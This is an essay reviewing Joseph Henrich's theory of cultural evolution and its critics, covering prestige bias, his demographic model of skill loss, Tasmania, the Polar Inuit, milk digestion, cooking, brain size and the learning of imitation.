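Copying healthy families requires the learner to judge who is healthy, and many skills are even harder to judge. A boy may need years of hunting before he can tell a skilled hunter from a lucky one. Henrich and the anthropologist Francisco Gil-White proposed in 2001 that people solve this problem by copying those whom others respect, a tendency called prestige bias. Learners offer skilled people deference, help and gifts in exchange for the chance to watch them and ask questions. A newcomer who cannot judge skill can still see who receives this treatment.

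Prestige in this sense differs from dominance, which rests on force or the threat of it. People give way to dominant people because they have to and avoid them when they can, but they seek out prestigious people and stay close to them.

Children seem to use other people's attention in this way. In 2012 Maciej Chudek, Henrich and two colleagues showed three- and four-year-olds a film in which bystanders watched one adult for ten seconds and ignored another. The odds of a child learning from the watched adult were more than twice the odds for the ignored one. Henrich also cites experiments in which people copy a demonstrator's pointless steps for opening a puzzle box, even when they are alone or have been told not to. They copy these steps more when the demonstrator is older and more prestigious. These experiments test whom people copy, so they cannot show whether people with prestige outside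 the laboratory are worth copying.

Clarke and Heyes think Henrich's theory needs to explain why people would copy good designs more often than bad ones, because better tools and recipes will only accumulate if they do. If people recognise good designs, the process is not blind, and individual intelligence deserves much of the credit. If they don't, culture might accumulate whatever gets copied most, whether or not it is useful.

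Clarke and Heyes suggest that people can pick up good tools without recognising them by copying the prestigious, as long as prestigious people are more likely than others to own good tools. The link can be weak, and it clearly fails in some cases, such as when a basketball star advertises insurance. It also depends on how people gain prestige. If they gain it through generosity, copying them could make a whole group more generous, but Clarke and Heyes find it harder to see how it would improve the group's tools.

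Copying older people is more promising for tools, since they have had longer to improve theirs. But that improvement comes from their own trial and error at least as much as from blind selection. Copying successful people raises a similar difficulty, because it takes some intelligence to tell who is successful and at what.

That last difficulty probably doesn't refute Henrich's theory, since the young hunter in the arrow example only has to notice who brings home the most meat. Judging results usually takes less insight than judging designs. But with manioc, the results are hard to judge too, because they appear late and have many possible causes.

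Conformist bias cannot fill this gap by itself, because it can protect a good practice once most people have it but holds back one that is still rare. Richerson and Boyd, who developed much of this theory, accept that individual learning matters most at the start, when there are few examples of an innovation to copy. On their account, some people must occasionally be clever or lucky, though people don't have to be clever all the time.

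A practice can also do what its users want and leave them with fewer children. Clarke and Heyes give the example of the contraceptive pill. For cultural evolution to affect genes in the way Henrich describes, useful practices must have helped people have more surviving children, at least for most of human history.

### What users understand

Henrich thinks that understanding a practice can ruin it. Naskapi hunters in Labrador used to heat a caribou's shoulder blade over coals and read the cracks as a map of where to hunt. Hunters who return to places where they have had success become predictable, and caribou can learn to avoid those places. The cracks were probably close to random, so they may have stopped the hunters from falling into a pattern. If the hunters had realised that the bone could not predict anything, they would probably have ignored it. The explanation is ingenious, but it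 only works if caribou do avoid places where they have met hunters and the cracks did not keep sending people the same way.

Asking people about their own tools is a more direct test. In the interview with Patel, Henrich describes how Jacob Harris, Kim Hill and Rob Boyd questioned the Hadza, a foraging people in Tanzania, about their bows. The Hadza understood some of the mechanics, which they could learn from using a bow. They could say little about what would happen with a different wood, because they had never tried one, and they did not understand the importance of how the wood compresses. This partial understanding is more than blind copying, but it suggests that people can keep making good bows without knowing why the wood was chosen.

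Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the same idea in a 2019 laboratory experiment. As the BBC describes it, participants moved weights along the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a slope as fast as possible, and each person's best effort went to the next person. Later participants built much faster wheels but showed no sign of understanding why some wheels were faster than others. This is good evidence that a design can improve without anyone having a correct theory of how it works.

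François Osiurak and colleagues partly repeated the experiment and reported in 2021 that understanding did improve along with the wheels. They argue that people reason about how a device works as they copy and adjust it. The two results may differ because practical understanding is hard to measure. Someone can have a feel for where a weight should go without being able to answer questions about it.

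The wheel in Derex's experiment is a much easier problem than manioc. Participants could see within seconds how fast each wheel went, and could keep a change that worked without knowing why. A cook who skips the two-day wait can't quickly see the effect on her family's health, though she learns the effect on the bread right away.

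## Group size, lost technology and genetic change

If know-how survives because people copy it, a population with few learners could lose it. Henrich uses the term "collective brain" for a population whose members learn from one another, and he thinks its size and connectedness affect how much know-how it can hold and create. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich 2004) turned this idea into a mathematical model.

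In the model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the population. Most end up worse than that person, but a few end up better through luck, error or experiment. Let α be the usual loss in copying, β the spread of the learners' results, and N the number of learners. Average skill then changes each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

In the formula, learners gain about β ln N in skill by aiming at the best of N people, who is that much better than the average. They then lose skill by copying imperfectly. The most common loss is α, but the average loss is a little smaller, α − 0.577β, because a few lucky learners do much better than the rest.

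Skill holds steady when the gain equals the loss, which happens when N = e^(α/β − 0.577). N is then about 616 learners if α/β is 7, and about 4,550 if the skill is harder to copy and α/β is 9. The table shows the change in average skill per generation, in units of β, before and after a population of 5,000 learners shrinks to 800.

| | 5,000 learners | 800 learners |
|---|---|---|
| Easier skill (α/β = 7) | +2.09 | +0.26 |
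| Harder skill (α/β = 9) | +0.09 | −1.74 |

After the population shrinks, people keep improving at the easier skill, though more slowly, but they get worse at the harder one every generation until they replace it with something simpler. An unusually gifted person can't stop the decline for long, because the next generation copies her imperfectly and is too small to produce enough lucky learners to make up for the loss.

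Henrich hoped that archaeologists would measure α and β by experiment. Without them the model is very flexible, since raising α/β from 7 to 9 makes the required population seven times larger. The model shows how a shrinking population could lose technology, but it would fit almost any real loss.

### Tasmania and the Polar Inuit

Henrich built the model to explain Tasmania's small toolkit. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians' toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and spear-throwers. About 4,000 people lived in Tasmania at the time. Henrich leaves out children and older people, and allows for men and women doing different work, which gives about 800 learners for each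 skill.

The Tasmanians seem to have had some of the missing tools and lost them. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, but fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear about 3,500 years ago. People had probably used some of them to make warm clothing, and the Tasmanians whom Europeans met wore only a wallaby skin over their shoulders and grease on their bodies. Fish bones also disappear about 3,800 years ago, though the archaeologist Everett Bassett suspects that they came from the stomachs of seals. Meanwhile, stone tools got slightly better, as the model predicts for easier skills.

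Henrich compares the Tasmanians with the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a colder place on similar food and had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn capes. He uses the comparison to answer the suggestion that the Tasmanians may have given up tools that were not worth the trouble in their climate. The Fuegians were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with people further north.

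Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) argue in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that if a shrinking population loses its hardest skills first, the Tasmanians should have stopped making canoes before bone points. Instead, bone points are the only artefact they are known to have stopped making, and a person could make one by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. The Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are harder to make. Sewn clothing would be a better example of a hard skill, but the evidence for it is indirect.

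The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a clearer case because their losses were recent. Boyd and colleagues report that explorers who spent winters with the group in 1853 and 1861 found it had no kayaks, bows or leisters, the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing. Their snow houses lacked the long entrances that keep heat in. Apparently an epidemic in the 1820s had killed the older people who knew how to make these things, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions.

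The surviving Polar Inuit remembered kayaks and bows but could not work out how to make them. They could not hunt caribou, and they caught few of the fish in their streams. Around 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools, and the Polar Inuit adopted them immediately. Their population, which had been falling, began to grow. Their new kayaks were wide like the Baffin Island ones, which suggests they learned the design from the newcomers.

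The Polar Inuit case is better evidence for dependence on inherited know-how than the stranded explorers are, because the Inuit were at home in the Arctic, knew what they were missing, and had about 40 years to reinvent it. But the case is a weak test of the 2004 model, in which skill declines because each generation copies imperfectly. The Inuit experts died suddenly and their tools were lost with them, so the young had nobody to copy.

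### Does group size matter?

Vaesen and colleagues also object that everyone in the model copies the most skilled person. Field studies suggest that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents, and in simulations where children copied only their parents, population size had no effect on skill. Later that year, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that people usually learn from their parents first and then copy someone more skilled if they find one. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters.

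Henrich had already added learning from parents to his model in 2004. If learners copy the best person only some of the time and their parents otherwise, skill changes more slowly, but the required population stays the same. This assumes, however, that children lose no skill on average when they copy their parents. If they lose some, the population has to be larger. The objection therefore makes large populations more important than Henrich's equation suggests, but it does not refute the model.

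Comparisons between real societies have given mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside a rival explanation, such as the risk of running out of food. Two found that larger populations had more complex technology, and six found no such link. Henrich and colleagues answer that census population is the wrong measure, because people also learn from neighbouring groups. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test without also measuring contact between groups. Both studies that found a link looked at food-producing societies, and *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size* mentions the possibility that population size matters more for them than for hunter-gatherers. If so, Tasmania's hunter-gatherers were a poor test of the effect.

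Laboratory results also conflict. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment in which participants made paper planes and tried to improve on those of earlier participants. Some could learn from one earlier participant, and others from two or four. The planes flew further over the generations only when people learned from one. Seeing several planes may have overloaded participants' memory. But people working alone improved about as much, so the task did not require culture. Showing people four planes is also a poor way to simulate a population of thousands.

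Henrich's side cites an experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues in which larger groups did better. Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the larger groups had done worse. It seems safe to say that a skill can die out when very few people know it, but the evidence that adding learners generally improves technology is much weaker.

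In March 2025 Patel asked Henrich whether AI systems could form a larger collective brain. Patel meant future systems that would be as capable as people, could copy everything they knew and could run in their billions. Henrich saw "great potential for expanding the collective brain", though he said he had no strong opinions. He worried that such systems might lose the errors, shocks and variety that lead to new ideas. He said that many inventions began as copying mistakes, and that events such as pandemics and wars bring new information into human societies. He thought running many different versions of a system might help. His concern fits the 2004 model, in which learners improve faster when their results vary more.

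### How culture could get started

Henrich's claim about genes starts from the question of why cumulative culture, if it is so useful, took off only in the human lineage. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so a bigger brain has to bring enough benefit to make up for it. The start-up problem is that a brain built for copying brings that benefit only if there is something worth copying, but useful know-how can't build up until animals are good at copying.

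Henrich's solution to this problem, as he explained to Patel, relies on large groups and a changing climate. Our ancestors of two or three million years ago may have lived on the savanna in groups of perhaps a few hundred, for protection against predators. If one ape in 200 discovers a useful trick, a group of 20 has about a 10 percent chance of including such an ape, while a group of 200 has a 63 percent chance. Watching others is therefore more likely to be worthwhile in the larger group, even before any culture has built up.

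The climate also became more changeable at about that time. Learning from others works best when the environment changes at a moderate rate. If it changes very slowly, natural selection can build the right behaviour into the genes, and if it changes very fast, what the parents know is out of date. Our ancestors also had ape-sized brains, and hands that could use tools.

Baboons live in large groups on the savanna too, and they went through the same changes in climate, so neither condition is enough by itself. Henrich's explanation depends on the whole combination of conditions. That makes it plausible but hard to test, especially since nobody knows how large the groups were.

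### Milk

Milk digestion in adults is the best-established example of gene-culture coevolution, in which cultural practices change which genes are favoured, and those genes change what culture is possible. Most mammals stop making lactase, the enzyme that breaks down the sugar in milk, after weaning, but about a third of human adults keep making it. Different mutations cause this in Europe, East Africa and Arabia, and in each region they are common among peoples with a history of herding. The repeated spread of the same ability among herders is strong evidence that dairying made it useful.

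Exactly how the gene helped is less certain. In 2022 Richard Evershed and colleagues compared milk residues in ancient European pots with DNA from more than 1,700 prehistoric people. Europeans were using milk about 9,000 years ago, but the gene was not common until about 3,000 years ago. The amount of milk people used did not explain when the gene spread. Signs of famine and disease explained it better. The diarrhoea caused by undigested milk sugar is unpleasant for a healthy adult but could kill someone already starving or ill.

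Culture can also make genetic change unnecessary. Fermentation removes some of the sugar from milk, and Mongolian herders eat a lot of fermented dairy food although very few of them have the gene that lets adults digest milk sugar. Dairying is less than 10,000 years old, so the example of milk shows that culture can change genes but gives little support to Henrich's claim that culture has been the main cause of human genetic change for perhaps two million years.

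### Fire and cooking

Cooking would be a much older case. In *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, Henrich (2023) attributes people's short colons, small stomachs, weak jaws and small teeth to fire and cooking. Cooked food is softer and easier to digest, so people who ate it could manage with less chewing and a smaller gut, which uses less energy. The anthropologist Richard Wrangham developed this argument before Henrich.

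People today depend on prepared food. Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler estimated in 1995 that the human gut is about 60 percent of the size expected for a primate of our size. In a German study of people who ate mostly raw food, about 30 percent of the women under 45 had irregular periods or none, even though they could buy good food all year.

The dates are the main problem. *Homo erectus* had smaller teeth than earlier human relatives nearly two million years ago, but the oldest fairly secure traces of fire in a cave, at Wonderwerk in South Africa, are about a million years old. Older fires may have left no trace, especially in the open. Guts do not fossilise, so researchers have to guess their size from ribs and hips. A 2020 reconstruction gave *Homo erectus* a wider and deeper chest than earlier reconstructions did, which makes an early reduction in the gut less certain.

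Stone tools, as well as fire, could have made food easier to chew. In 2016 Katherine Zink and Daniel Lieberman measured how people chewed raw goat meat and root vegetables. They calculated that a diet of one-third sliced meat and two-thirds pounded roots would require about 26 percent less chewing force than a diet of unprepared roots. Tools are part of culture too, so this would still support Henrich, though it would make fire less important.

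Some changes in the jaw are not genetic. Henrich notes that softer farm diets gave people an overbite by changing how their jaws grew during their lifetimes. On current evidence, food preparation probably helped shape human jaws and guts, but it is uncertain whether cooking started the process.

### Have brains shrunk?

Henrich thinks human brains grew over the last two million years because people needed to store and use more know-how. He told Patel that brains have been shrinking for the last 10,000 years, and that "we've actually been getting dumber". He attributes this to specialisation, because each person needs to know less once a society divides its skills among potters, farmers and smiths. He compares this to ants, whose brains shrink when different ants do different jobs.

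Researchers disagree about whether this shrinking happened. In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues analysed 985 skulls and concluded that brains became smaller about 3,000 years ago, much later than Henrich's date. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski replied in 2022 that only 23 of the skulls came from the critical period. They found no decline in brain size over the last 30,000 years. DeSilva's group answered in 2023 that brains have shrunk and that the open questions are when and why.

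Even if brains did shrink, people may not have become less intelligent. Henrich puts the correlation between brain size and IQ at 0.24, so brain size accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in IQ. Patel mentioned ancient DNA that seemed to show selection for intelligence in Europe over the last 10,000 years. Henrich objected that the genes predict years of schooling, which may depend on being able to sit still for long periods. Neither had good evidence about how intelligent people were 10,000 years ago.

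### Cooperation and migration

Henrich also thinks culture made people more cooperative by nature. Groups with norms such as sharing food did better than their rivals, so these norms spread. But a gene for helping one's group can be bad for the person who carries it. It can still spread if groups differ enough genetically and those with many helpers do much better than the others, but migration reduces the genetic differences between groups.

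Let F be the share of genetic variation that lies between groups. Roughly speaking, the gene's benefit to the group has to exceed its harm to the individual by a factor of (1 − F)/F. In 2009 Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath estimated F at about 0.005 for neighbouring peoples, which makes the factor about 200. They estimated the cultural equivalent of F at about 0.08, which makes the factor about 12. Migrants bring their genes with them but often adopt local customs, so groups can stay culturally distinct while their genes mix.

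Competition between groups is therefore much more likely to spread customs than genes. Henrich can accept this, because he thinks the genetic change happened mainly inside groups. People who broke the rules faced punishment or a bad reputation and probably left fewer children, which favoured genes for docility and learning norms quickly. Groups need not differ genetically for this to happen, but they must enforce similar norms for many generations.

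### Is imitation itself learned?

Clarke and Heyes sympathise with Henrich's general view that culture explains human success. But Cecilia Heyes argues in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that imitation and similar skills are themselves culturally learned, much as reading is. A baby cannot see its own face, so it has to learn which of its movements matches another person's smile. Heyes thinks it learns this through ordinary association, when adults copy its expressions or it looks in a mirror. In her view, genes supply a friendly temperament, an interest in faces and a powerful general ability to learn, but no special mechanism for imitation.

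If newborns could imitate, it would be hard to believe that imitation is learned, since they have had no time to learn it. Studies from the 1970s onwards reported that newborns copy adults who stick out their tongues. In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 babies at one, three, six and nine weeks old, using 11 actions and objects. The babies were no more likely to stick out their tongues after seeing an adult do it than after seeing something else. Andrew Meltzoff, who ran the original study, and his colleagues reanalysed the data and argued that the babies had copied this one gesture.

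Heyes also cites a study by Fiona McEwen and colleagues (2007) of more than 5,000 two-year-old twins. If genes explain why some children imitate better than others, identical twins should be much more alike in this ability than fraternal twins, but they were only modestly more alike. The researchers attributed about 30 percent of the differences in imitation to genes and 42 percent to surroundings that twins share, such as their home.

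Henrich could answer that an ability can be genetic even if it appears after birth, as adult teeth do. He could also say that the twin study explains differences between children, but not where the ability to imitate came from. Genes make people grow legs, even though accidents cause nearly all the differences in how many legs people have. Both answers are sound, but they show only that imitation could have a genetic basis.

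Apes raised among people provide a more direct test. In 1993 Michael Tomasello and colleagues found that three such apes copied new actions with objects about as often as toddlers did, while apes raised by their mothers did much worse. The result supports Heyes, though the sample was very small.
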